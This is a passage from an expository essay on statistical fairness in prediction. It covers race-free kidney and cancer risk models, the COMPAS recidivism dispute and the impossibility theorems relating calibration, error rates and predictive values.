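Now suppose that living in the South does lower students' grades by 4 points, because of a long bus ride. Pope and Sydnor's method would keep this 4-point difference. The ordinary blind model would predict a 10-point difference between the districts, and a model without the district would predict none. The method can therefore be more accurate than a ban on contentious variables. Prince and Schwarcz suggest a similar idea in the *Iowa Law Review*. One of their possible remedies for proxy discrimination is to require firms to use models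 that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

The method doesn't meet every standard, though. These are the results for students who scored 50, without the bus ride:

| Model | Prediction in the North | Prediction in the South | Average error for Greens | Average error for Blues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses group | 70 for Greens, 60 for Blues | 70 for Greens, 60 for Blues | 0 | 0 |
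| Omits group, uses district | 68 | 62 | −3.2 | +3.2 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 65 | 65 | −5 | +5 |

Pope and Sydnor's method has larger group errors than the ordinary blind model because it removes the proxy that was partly correcting them. It also breaches any norm against using the attribute at all, since the analyst needs to know every past student's group. It satisfies the weaker norm that applicants who differ only in group should get the same prediction. So the method doesn't refute Danks and London, but it shows that "don't use sex" is ambiguous. The rule could forbid using sex to fit the model, using it to make a prediction, or letting it affect the prediction through other variables.

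*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) studies a more drastic adjustment, which removes from each predictor the part linearly associated with the sensitive attribute. For example, a student's test score would become the number of points above or below the average for the student's own group. This makes the average prediction the same for every group, even if their average outcomes differ.

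The loss of predictive power is easy to calculate when there is only one predictor and the group affects the outcome only through it. Suppose test scores explain 50% of the variance in grades, and 20% of the variance in test scores is between the groups. The adjusted scores would then explain 80% as much, or 40% of the variance in grades. The university would also need to know or estimate each new applicant's group to adjust the scores, so this method breaches the norm against using the attribute to make a prediction.

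### When sex stands in for something else

Danks and London also describe a harder case. Suppose sex is correlated with some trait T that predicts job performance. Nobody objects to employers using T, but it is hard to measure, so an employer uses sex instead. Danks and London say that this still seems morally biased, but that the moral standard is less clear when sex is only a proxy. They don't claim to know whether the employer may do this.

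T is a legitimate thing for the employer to care about, and sex may be the only available evidence of it, but accepting this defense would permit too much. Employers and insurers usually think sex matters only because it indicates something else, such as physical strength or driving habits. If that were enough to justify using sex, a norm against using it would forbid almost nothing. Using sex this way would also mean judging individual women by a trait that other women have but they may lack.

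Pensions are a real example. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power used to make female employees pay almost 15% more into its pension fund than male employees, because women live longer on average and so collect their pensions for longer. A person's lifespan is much like T, because a pension fund has a good reason to care about it but can't know it in advance. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but held that the higher contributions were illegal sex discrimination. It reasoned that many individual women don't live as long as the average man.

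The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result for insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). EU law had allowed insurers to charge men and women different prices if actuarial data supported the difference. The court struck down this exemption, effective December 2012.

Someone has to bear the cost of ignoring the information. Suppose a pension pays $12,000 a year, and men live an average of 15 years after retiring and women live 18. Ignoring interest, the pension costs $180,000 for the average man and $216,000 for the average woman. If there are equal numbers of each, a fund that charges everyone the same has to charge $198,000. Men then pay $18,000 more than their expected cost, and women pay $18,000 less. With car insurance, a single price tends to make young women pay more instead, because young men have more expensive accidents.

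If people can choose whether to buy, the price may also change who buys. Some men might decide that a pension at $198,000 is a bad deal. If enough men declined that women made up 60% of customers, the fund would have to charge $201,600 to break even. A compulsory workplace pension avoids this problem.

Sometimes the best solution is to find a way to measure T. For example, a car insurer can install a device that records how far and how fast a customer drives. If knowing the customer's sex doesn't improve predictions based on these readings, the insurer no longer has to choose between being accurate and ignoring sex. Customers do lose some privacy, however.

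### Estimating kidney function

Kidney medicine shows the effects of deleting an informative attribute and of replacing it with a better measurement. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), or how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The standard equation therefore included a race term, which gave Black patients a higher GFR estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level.

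Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared this equation with two alternatives. The first simply deleted the race term, as some hospitals had already done, so that Black patients got the estimate for non-Black patients. The second was a new equation that they fitted without race. They tested all three on 4,050 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly. The median errors, in milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface, were:

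| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| With the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The refitted equation underestimates one group and overestimates the other, as the derivation predicts. Compared with the equation that includes race, it moved the median error by 7.3 for Black participants and 3.4 for everyone else. This ratio of about two to one also roughly fits the derivation, because the data used for fitting had about two non-Black participants for every Black one. When Inker and colleagues varied the Black share of the data from 0 to 100%, the error within each group changed, but the difference between the groups' errors stayed the same.

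The equation with the race term had no bias for either group in the data used to develop it. In the new data, however, it was also biased, overestimating the GFR of Black participants. Using a sensitive attribute doesn't guarantee accuracy in a different population.

For Black participants, the equation with the race term and the refitted one have median errors of almost the same size, in opposite directions. A hospital can't choose between them by the size of the error alone, because the two errors have different consequences. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis or a transplant, while one that is too low can lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease in healthy people or to withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with poor kidney function.

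US transplant authorities decided that the delays were worse. In June 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) barred equations that include race. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* explains that these equations could delay when a Black candidate's waiting time started to count. Since January 2023, another policy has let affected candidates recover the lost time.

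The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates have received such credits, with a median gain of 1.7 years. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Their transplant rate rose soon after the change and then leveled off.

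Inker and colleagues also tested an equation that used another blood marker, cystatin C, without creatinine or race. It had almost no bias in either group, though it was less precise for individuals. A race-free equation that combined both markers was more accurate than the race-free creatinine equations, and the difference between the groups was smaller. Race had been a proxy for whatever makes creatinine levels differ between people whose kidneys work equally well, much as sex is a proxy for T. Doctors could do without most of that information if they added a second blood test, so the choice was forced partly because laboratories relied on one marker.

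Many laboratories still rely on creatinine, and recent studies have found that the race-free creatinine equation has large errors in some groups. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* tested it on patients in the UK. It underestimated GFR by 7.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 in South Asian patients, and the overestimate could delay treatment. The old equation distinguished only Black from non-Black patients, so it had no term for South Asian patients either. The race-free equation's estimate was within 30% of the measured value for 72.6% of patients, compared with 68.9% for the old one, so removing race slightly improved this measure of accuracy.

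Larger errors don't necessarily change many diagnoses. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the two equations in a multiethnic European population. The race-free equation classified more participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin as having kidney disease, and fewer of the others. But the two equations agreed about whether a person had kidney disease in almost 99% of cases or more.

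### How much accuracy is lost

When developers remove race from a model, it can lose almost no accuracy overall and still become much worse for one group. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used records from 931,186 women to test the removal of race and ethnicity from a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen women for breast cancer. Accuracy fell only from 0.682 to 0.677 on a common measure, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random woman who develops the cancer than to a random woman who doesn't.

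The effect on particular groups was much larger. Among women screened every year, the original model predicted the right number of advanced cancers for each group. Without race, it predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women, and 28% more than occurred in Asian women. The original model had rated 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk, but the race-free model rated only 47.5% of them that way.

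This has little effect on the overall measure, which is based on how the model ranks women, most of whom were white. A model that lowers every Black woman's estimated risk by the same proportion still ranks Black women in the same order relative to each other. Including race also has a drawback. The original model rated 58.5% of all Black women as at intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% for the race-free model. Most of these women will never have advanced breast cancer, and extra screening can lead to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

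*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The model was 76.8% accurate whether or not it used race. But including race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for white patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients.

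Accuracy is a weaker reason for using race here than in the breast cancer model, because admission is a doctor's decision, whereas cancer is a fact about the patient. If doctors were admitting too few Black patients, a model that included race would reproduce their mistake more closely.

Studies of other models report different effects from excluding sensitive attributes. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared five types of model with and without race. For some, adding race made little or no difference to accuracy or fairness. For others, it could make the results much fairer, but could occasionally make them worse. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) argues that leaving out sensitive attributes can reduce both fairness and explanatory power. These findings are compatible because the effect of excluding an attribute depends on how much it adds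 to the other features, which varies between datasets.

A prediction error also matters less if it doesn't change what anyone does. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues studied models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025). They made each model race-blind by averaging its predictions across races, weighting each race by its share of the people with the same other risk factors. Unlike Pope and Sydnor's weights, these depend on the other features, so proxies keep their influence. The blind predictions were badly wrong for some groups, but 98% of people got the same recommendation about heart disease treatment whether or not the model used race. The figure was 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer.

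Most people's risk is far enough from the treatment threshold that a moderate error doesn't move them across it. Those who do cross are usually close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are nearly equal, so a wrong recommendation does them little harm. For heart disease, Coots and colleagues estimated that including race would add about 0.5% to the net benefit of the race-blind model. They assumed that the models with race were correct. If those models were wrong about some groups, the true benefit could be different.

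This seems to conflict with the large changes that Kerlikowske and colleagues found, but much of the difference comes from whom we count. Black women had about 9% of the annual mammograms in their study. If a third of Black women move to a lower risk category, only about 3% of all women do. So 97% of people can get the same recommendation even if the change affects a large part of one group.

Including race in the prediction also matters more when treatment is scarce. Coots and colleagues considered a hypothetical in which only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could get statins, although many people below that level would benefit. Patients near the cutoff would then have much more to lose from a wrong prediction, and including race would increase the net benefit for Black patients by about 15%. Transplants are scarce too, so an error that would hardly matter in an ordinary decision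 about statins could matter a great deal on a kidney waiting list.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of American medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools. One common argument for abandoning them is that race is a social category and not a biological one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) objects that its advocates haven't explained why a social category shouldn't be used for prediction. Poverty, for example, is also social, and it predicts many diseases.

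A better argument is that using race may entrench inequalities or offend patients, and that avoiding this is worth some accuracy. *What is the general Welfare?* points out that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up. The answer may also vary between groups, because some lose more than others when a model ignores race. In the breast cancer model, Black women would lose the most, since the race-free model misses many more of their cancers.

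## Whether one algorithm can meet every statistical standard

Danks and London's forced choice between accuracy and ignoring sex would disappear if there were no norm against using sex. But statistical standards can also conflict with one another, and permission to use more information doesn't fix this. Many people first heard of the problem in 2016, during an argument about the software for predicting reoffending that journalists had called racially biased.

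### The argument over COMPAS

The software was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

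Reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and looked up which defendants the police arrested for a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts and treats any medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
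| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score.

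Northpointe pointed to the bottom row. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that the company's standard was that flagged defendants should be equally likely to reoffend whether they are Black or white, and that COMPAS roughly met it. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a similar argument about the three risk levels. In the low-risk category, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. They said the difference in base rates describes how defendants and the justice system behave, and is not a bias in the test.

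They also complained that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But the cutoff doesn't explain the result. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

ProPublica's data mistakenly included too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates, which are calculated separately for people who reoffended and people who didn't, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

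COMPAS had different error rates for Black and white defendants, but a given score corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica judged the algorithm by its error rates, while Northpointe judged it by whether its scores were equally predictive for both races.

### An earlier version of the dispute

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces a similar debate among American psychologists to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which people began to ask whether tests for jobs and colleges were discriminatory. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some group. Thorndike objected that this definition ignored how error rates differ between groups when their base rates differ. He proposed that the number of people selected from each group should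 be proportional to the number who would succeed.

In 1971 Darlington put the rival definitions into a common form, using three correlations: between group and test score, between group and later success, and between test score and later success. Write these as r(G,T), r(G,S) and r(T,S). If the variables are normally distributed, the definitions become:

Cleary: r(G,T) = r(G,S) / r(T,S)

Thorndike: r(G,T) = r(G,S)

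Darlington's addition: r(G,T) = r(G,S) × r(T,S)

The last one holds when test scores don't depend on group among people who go on to be equally successful. It is similar to ProPublica's standard.

Suppose group and success have a correlation of 0.2, and the test has a correlation of 0.5 with success. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and test score, Thorndike's requires 0.2, and the last definition requires 0.1. A test has only one such correlation, so it can satisfy at most one of these definitions. If the test had a correlation of only 0.1 with success, Cleary's definition would require a correlation of 2 between group and test score, which is impossible.

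Darlington proved that the definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or if group and success are uncorrelated. Over the next few years, other researchers proposed equal true positive rates and equal predictive values as definitions. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on such definitions had largely stopped by the end of the decade, partly because nobody could say when one was better than another.

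### A short proof

The modern result has the same two exceptions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered algorithms that give everyone a score between 0 and 1. They asked when such an algorithm can meet these conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in every group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in every group.
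- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in every group.

The last two conditions are versions of equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates for scores instead of flags.

Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who don't. Take a group with base rate p. If its scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal p. For example, if half the group has a score of 0.8 and half has 0.2, then 80% of the first half and 20% of the second have the outcome, so the base rate is 50%, the same as the average score. The group's average is also made up of x and y, in proportion to how many people have the outcome:

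p = px + (1 − p)y

Now move px to the left:

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

The left side is the total amount by which the scores of people who have the outcome fall short of a perfect 1. The right side is the total score given to people who don't have it. Since the two sides are equal, any score missing from people with the outcome has gone to people without it.

If x is less than 1, we can divide both sides by (1 − p)(1 − x):

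y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in every group, the left side is too. But the right side is the odds of the outcome, which differ if the base rates differ. So x and y can be the same in groups with different base rates only if x is 1, and then y has to be 0. Since no score is above 1 or below 0, these averages mean that everyone who has the outcome gets exactly 1 and everyone else gets exactly 0, so the algorithm is never wrong.

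For example, suppose an algorithm is calibrated in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both. Then people without the outcome must average 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The algorithm can equalize one of these averages across the groups, but the other will differ.

If the base rates are equal, all the conditions can hold without perfect prediction. An algorithm could simply give everybody the base rate.

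The proof holds whether the scores come from a model that uses race, a model that doesn't, or a judge's hunches. It also applies outside criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Unless a test for carriers is perfect, either its probabilities are skewed for at least one sex, or non-carriers of one sex get higher probabilities on average than non-carriers of the other, or the same is true of carriers.

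The proof requires calibration in the strict sense, and a COMPAS score of 7 isn't a probability. COMPAS's defenders showed only that people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate in both races. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, notes that this weaker condition can be compatible with equal average scores, even if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. But when a court uses the scores to flag people, a version of the conflict returns, whatever numbers the scores use.

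### The same conflict with flags

Chouldechova derives that version from an identity that connects the base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. The share of the group that has the outcome and is flagged is p(1 − FNR). There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − p gives the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged.

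If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, everything on the right side is equal except p/(1 − p). Their false positive rates therefore have to differ. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and a model has a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
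| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the outcome, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Have the outcome, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Don't have the outcome, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Don't have the outcome, not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

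Someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The model could make the false positive rates equal at 20% by flagging 160 of the 800 people in the second group who don't have the outcome. But then that group would have 160 correct flags and 160 wrong ones, so the predictive value of a flag there would fall from 80% to 50%.

(There is an exception besides perfect prediction and equal base rates. A model that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in every group, and it can miss the same share of people in each. Few real models are like this.)

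The identity explains part of the COMPAS result. If the base rates stayed as ProPublica reported them, and both races had the overall predictive value of 61% and the overall false negative rate of 37%, the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of that gap would remain. But the false negative rates would be equal, instead of 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. With equal predictive values, some imbalance was unavoidable, but the identity didn't require both error rates to favor white defendants. Whether Northpointe could have built a model with equal false negative rates and the same predictive value depends on the information it had, which the identity doesn't cover.

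In *The impossibility of “fairness”*, Miconi (2017) adds Thorndike's old standard, which compares the number of people flagged with the number who have the outcome. COMPAS failed this standard too. Among Black defendants, it flagged 59% and 51% reoffended; among white defendants, it flagged 35% and 39% reoffended. Miconi calls this a difference in harshness. He proves that if base rates differ and a model makes both kinds of mistake, equal harshness rules out equal rates of both kinds of mistake across groups. It also rules out a flag and the absence of a flag both being equally informative in every group.

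Parts of different standards can still be compatible. In each group in the table above, the model flags as many people as have the outcome, so it is equally harsh to both groups. Its PPV and FNR are also the same in both. The false positive rate differs, and so does the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, which is 20% in the first group and 5% in the second.

### Dividing the same people in different ways

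All of this assumes that we divide the population in one way, such as by race. The results for COMPAS change if we divide the same defendants by sex. In ProPublica's analysis, 61.2% of men with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with only 47.5% of women with a high-risk score. The score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, even though it corresponded to about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

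Stewart shows that fixing a problem like this for one way of dividing people into groups can make it impossible to fix for another, even if we care about only one standard. Suppose the standard is calibration, and the population is three people: a Black man who reoffends, a white man who doesn't and a Black woman who reoffends. If an imperfect algorithm is calibrated for men and for women, it has to give the woman a score of 1, because she is the only woman and she reoffends. It has to give both men 1/2, because the only other calibrated scores for them, 1 for the Black man and 0 for the white man, would make the algorithm perfect. But then the Black man is the only Black person with a score of 1/2, and he reoffends, so that score is too low for Black people. In this population, only a perfect algorithm is calibrated for both sexes and both races.

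This is less worrying than it sounds. The example works because no two people share both a race and a sex. In a court with thousands of defendants, an algorithm could give everyone the base rate for their own combination of race and sex. Those scores would be calibrated by race and by sex, and they would be imperfect as long as some combination included both people who reoffend and people who don't. Stewart has another example with less extreme base rates, but it uses six people and again gives each of them a unique combination of race and sex. For calibration, then, this kind of impossibility needs a tiny population or a very fine division. (Using these base rates would of course break any rule against using race or sex.)

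Combinations of groups cause a more practical problem. Suppose 600 people have a score of 2/3, and these are the numbers who reoffend, adapted from another of Stewart's examples:

| | Black | White | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 100 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Women | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 300 |
| Total | 200 of 300 | 200 of 300 | 400 of 600 |

The score is exactly right for Black people, white people, men and women, but it is too low for Black women, all of whom reoffend, and too high for Black men, half of whom do. An analyst who checked the score by race and by sex separately would find nothing wrong. Error rates can also be equal across races and across sexes but differ between groups defined by both.

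Checking the combinations instead would solve this, because an algorithm that is calibrated for every combination of race and sex is also calibrated for each race and each sex. Stewart proves that the same is true of equal error rates. But each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, and adding a trait with five values makes 200. Some will contain too few people to estimate a reoffending rate reliably.

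No algorithm that makes mistakes can be calibrated for every possible group. A group can be a single person, whose reoffending rate is either 0% or 100%, so the algorithm would have to give each person the correct score of exactly 0 or 1. Anyone who searches through enough groups will therefore find one for which an imperfect algorithm is not calibrated.

### How close an algorithm can come

These proofs concern exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that people who build models would often accept a difference of a few percentage points, and that many models satisfy all the supposedly incompatible standards within that margin.

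Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If an algorithm comes close to meeting their conditions, then either the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. How close depends on the tolerance. Theirs is relative, so a tolerance of 1% means that one group's average score may be about 1% higher or lower than the other's. With that tolerance, the base rates must be within 10.5 points of each other, or else people with the outcome must have an average score of at least 0.895 in both groups. This is still a serious restriction. With a tolerance of 5%, the base rates only have to be within about 32 points, or the average score at least 0.68. Most of the base-rate gaps that people argue about are smaller than 32 points, so the approximate theorem doesn't rule much out at 5%. (It doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can succeed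 in those cases, either.)

Chouldechova's identity gives a more useful answer for flags. Suppose the PPV, FNR and FPR can each differ between two groups by up to the same number of points. The table shows the smallest whole number of points that the identity allows, for models of different quality. The PPV and FNR in the headings are averages across the two groups.

| Base rates | PPV 60%, FNR 40% | PPV 80%, FNR 20% | PPV 95%, FNR 5% |
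| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 40% | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 50% and 30% | 9 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| 50% and 20% | 13 points | 8 points | 3 points |

With a tolerance of 5 points, even a mediocre model can meet the standards when base rates differ by 10 points. A fairly good model just misses them when the gap is 20 points, and only a very accurate one can meet them when it is 30. COMPAS had a gap of 12 points and modest accuracy, so it was close to the limit of what a 5-point tolerance allows. A tolerance of 6 points would be enough for it to meet the standards. For instance, Black and white defendants could have predictive values of 64% and 58%, false negative rates of 40% and 34%, and false positive rates of about 36% and 31%.

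Bell and colleagues reach similar conclusions by having a computer count the possible combinations. With a 5-point tolerance, they found solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. More accurate models had more solutions. They also give an exact formula for a version of the problem that replaces predictive value with overall accuracy. With a 5-point tolerance, every pair of error rates qualifies if the gap is 10 points, and three quarters do if it is 20. But that version is easier to satisfy, because a model that misclassifies 20% of people with the outcome and 20% of those without it is 80% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates.

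They then tested the idea on five real datasets, with outcomes including exams, loans, diabetes and employment. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a trait such as sex, they used a computer to search for a suitable list of people to flag. Mistakes had to make up 30% of the list, and the PPV and both error rates had to be close across groups. The search found such a list for 29 of the combinations.

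The computer had everyone's outcome when it made the list. A school that wants to find students at risk of failing doesn't know who will fail, so it can't choose its mistakes this way. The experiment shows that a suitable set of flags exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that produces it.

The size of the gap in base rates didn't predict the failures very well. In data on commuting times, base rates differed by as much as 21 points between racial groups, and the computer still found suitable lists. It found none for one Ukrainian exam outcome with base rates of about 4% for girls and 11% for boys. Bell and colleagues think that base rates near 50% make the problem easier, but the identity allows a solution for the Ukrainian exam. With a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 50% for both sexes, the false positive rates would be about 1% and 2.6%, well within 5 points of each other.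 Something else in the experiment must have kept the computer from finding a solution, perhaps the small samples or the way the researchers expressed the tolerance.

Bell and colleagues also found that flagging fewer people can help, for example when a program has few places. They explain that a well-calibrated model's shortest list contains the people it rates most likely to have the outcome, so its predictive value is higher. There is also a less encouraging reason. If the groups again have base rates of 50% and 20% and the PPV stays at 80%, but the model misses 90% of the people who have the outcome, the false positive rates are 2.5% and about 0.6%. They are less than 2 points apart, mostly because the model flags hardly anyone.

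A person without the outcome is still four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. When the groups have equal PPV and FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates always equals the ratio of their odds of the outcome. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 4 to 1, however accurate the model is. A better model reduces the difference in percentage points but not the ratio. With COMPAS's base rates, the ratio would be about 1.6 to 1. So in the same case, the standards may be compatible for a developer who allows a difference of 5 percentage points, but not for one who requires the rates to be within 5% of each other.

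The number of groups also matters. Bell and colleagues point out that splitting the races by sex can widen the largest gap in base rates but can't narrow it. For example, if 30% of one race reoffends overall, the rate might be 38% for its men and 22% for its women. A tolerance large enough for the races may therefore be too small for groups defined by both race and sex.

Allowing a small error hardly helps if an algorithm must be calibrated for every possible group. Stewart proves that an algorithm can be calibrated to within 0.05 for every group only if each person's score is within 0.05 of the actual outcome, so everyone who reoffends would need a score of at least 0.95 and everyone else a score of at most 0.05.

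## Whether all the competing standards are requirements of fairness

The impossibility theorems prove that an algorithm usually can't meet every statistical standard at once, but they don't establish whether it should. If some of the standards have nothing to do with fairness, a developer can break them without treating anybody unfairly, so the conflict between the standards isn't a conflict between requirements of fairness.

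In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven criteria that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness, including calibration, equal error rates and equal predictive values. He argues that none of them is a requirement, except perhaps calibration. He is concerned specifically with whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. Rejecting a job applicant for poor eye contact may be unfair, but it isn't unfair in this way if eye contact has no connection with the applicant's group.

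Hedden takes a plainly fair algorithm and checks which criteria it violates. One violation is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that criterion.

### People, coins and rooms

Everyone in a population receives a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room.

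In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. For example, 9 of the 12 coins labeled 0.75 land heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
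| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
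| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average score of people whose coins landed heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins landed tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, but the rooms differ in all ten rows below them, each of which corresponds to one of Hedden's criteria. The algorithm meets only one criterion, calibration. Yet it is hard to see what anyone in either room could complain about, because the label is the right thing to look at, no other method could be expected to predict better, and a person who moved to the other room would keep the same score.

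The error rates differ because the rooms contain different mixes of easy and hard cases. Room A's coins mostly land as expected from their labels, while room B's coins are close to fair, so the algorithm makes more mistakes in room B. If 10 people with two-tailed coins joined room B, its false positive rate would fall from 4 in 10 to 4 in 20, even though nobody already there would get a different score.

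Hedden's rooms have equal base rates, so the conflicts there can't be blamed on unequal ones, as such conflicts often are. An algorithm could meet the conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues studied by assigning everyone in the rooms a score of 0.5, the base rate, but it would be useless.

Someone might object that guessing coin flips can't be unfair because the guesses have no consequences. Hedden replies that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions, and the algorithm would still not treat anyone differently because of their room. He also points to philosophers who think a belief can wrong a person by itself, such as the belief that a Black guest at a club must be on the staff.

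### The case against equal false positive rates

In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Long (2021) discusses fewer standards than Hedden but concludes outright that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant and does not measure fairness.

Part of Long's argument is that using miscalibrated scores is equivalent to applying the wrong thresholds. Suppose a score of 0.5 means a 40% risk of reoffending for Greens and a 60% risk for Blues. A judge who detains everyone with a score of 0.5 or more will detain some Greens who are less dangerous than Blues who go free. With calibrated scores, the judge can avoid this by applying one threshold to everybody. But if the groups have different base rates, one threshold will usually produce different error rates, and equalizing those rates requires a different risk threshold for each group.

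Equal rates can also come from treating some people worse. If a model has a lower false positive rate in one group, wrongly flagging more people in that group would equalize the rates without helping anyone. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, credits Long with a case like this, where the rates are equalized by making a score less accurate for a protected group.

This shows that equal false positive rates don't guarantee fairness, but they may still be relevant to it. An employer could equalize men's and women's pay by cutting the men's wages, yet few people would conclude from this that unequal pay never matters.

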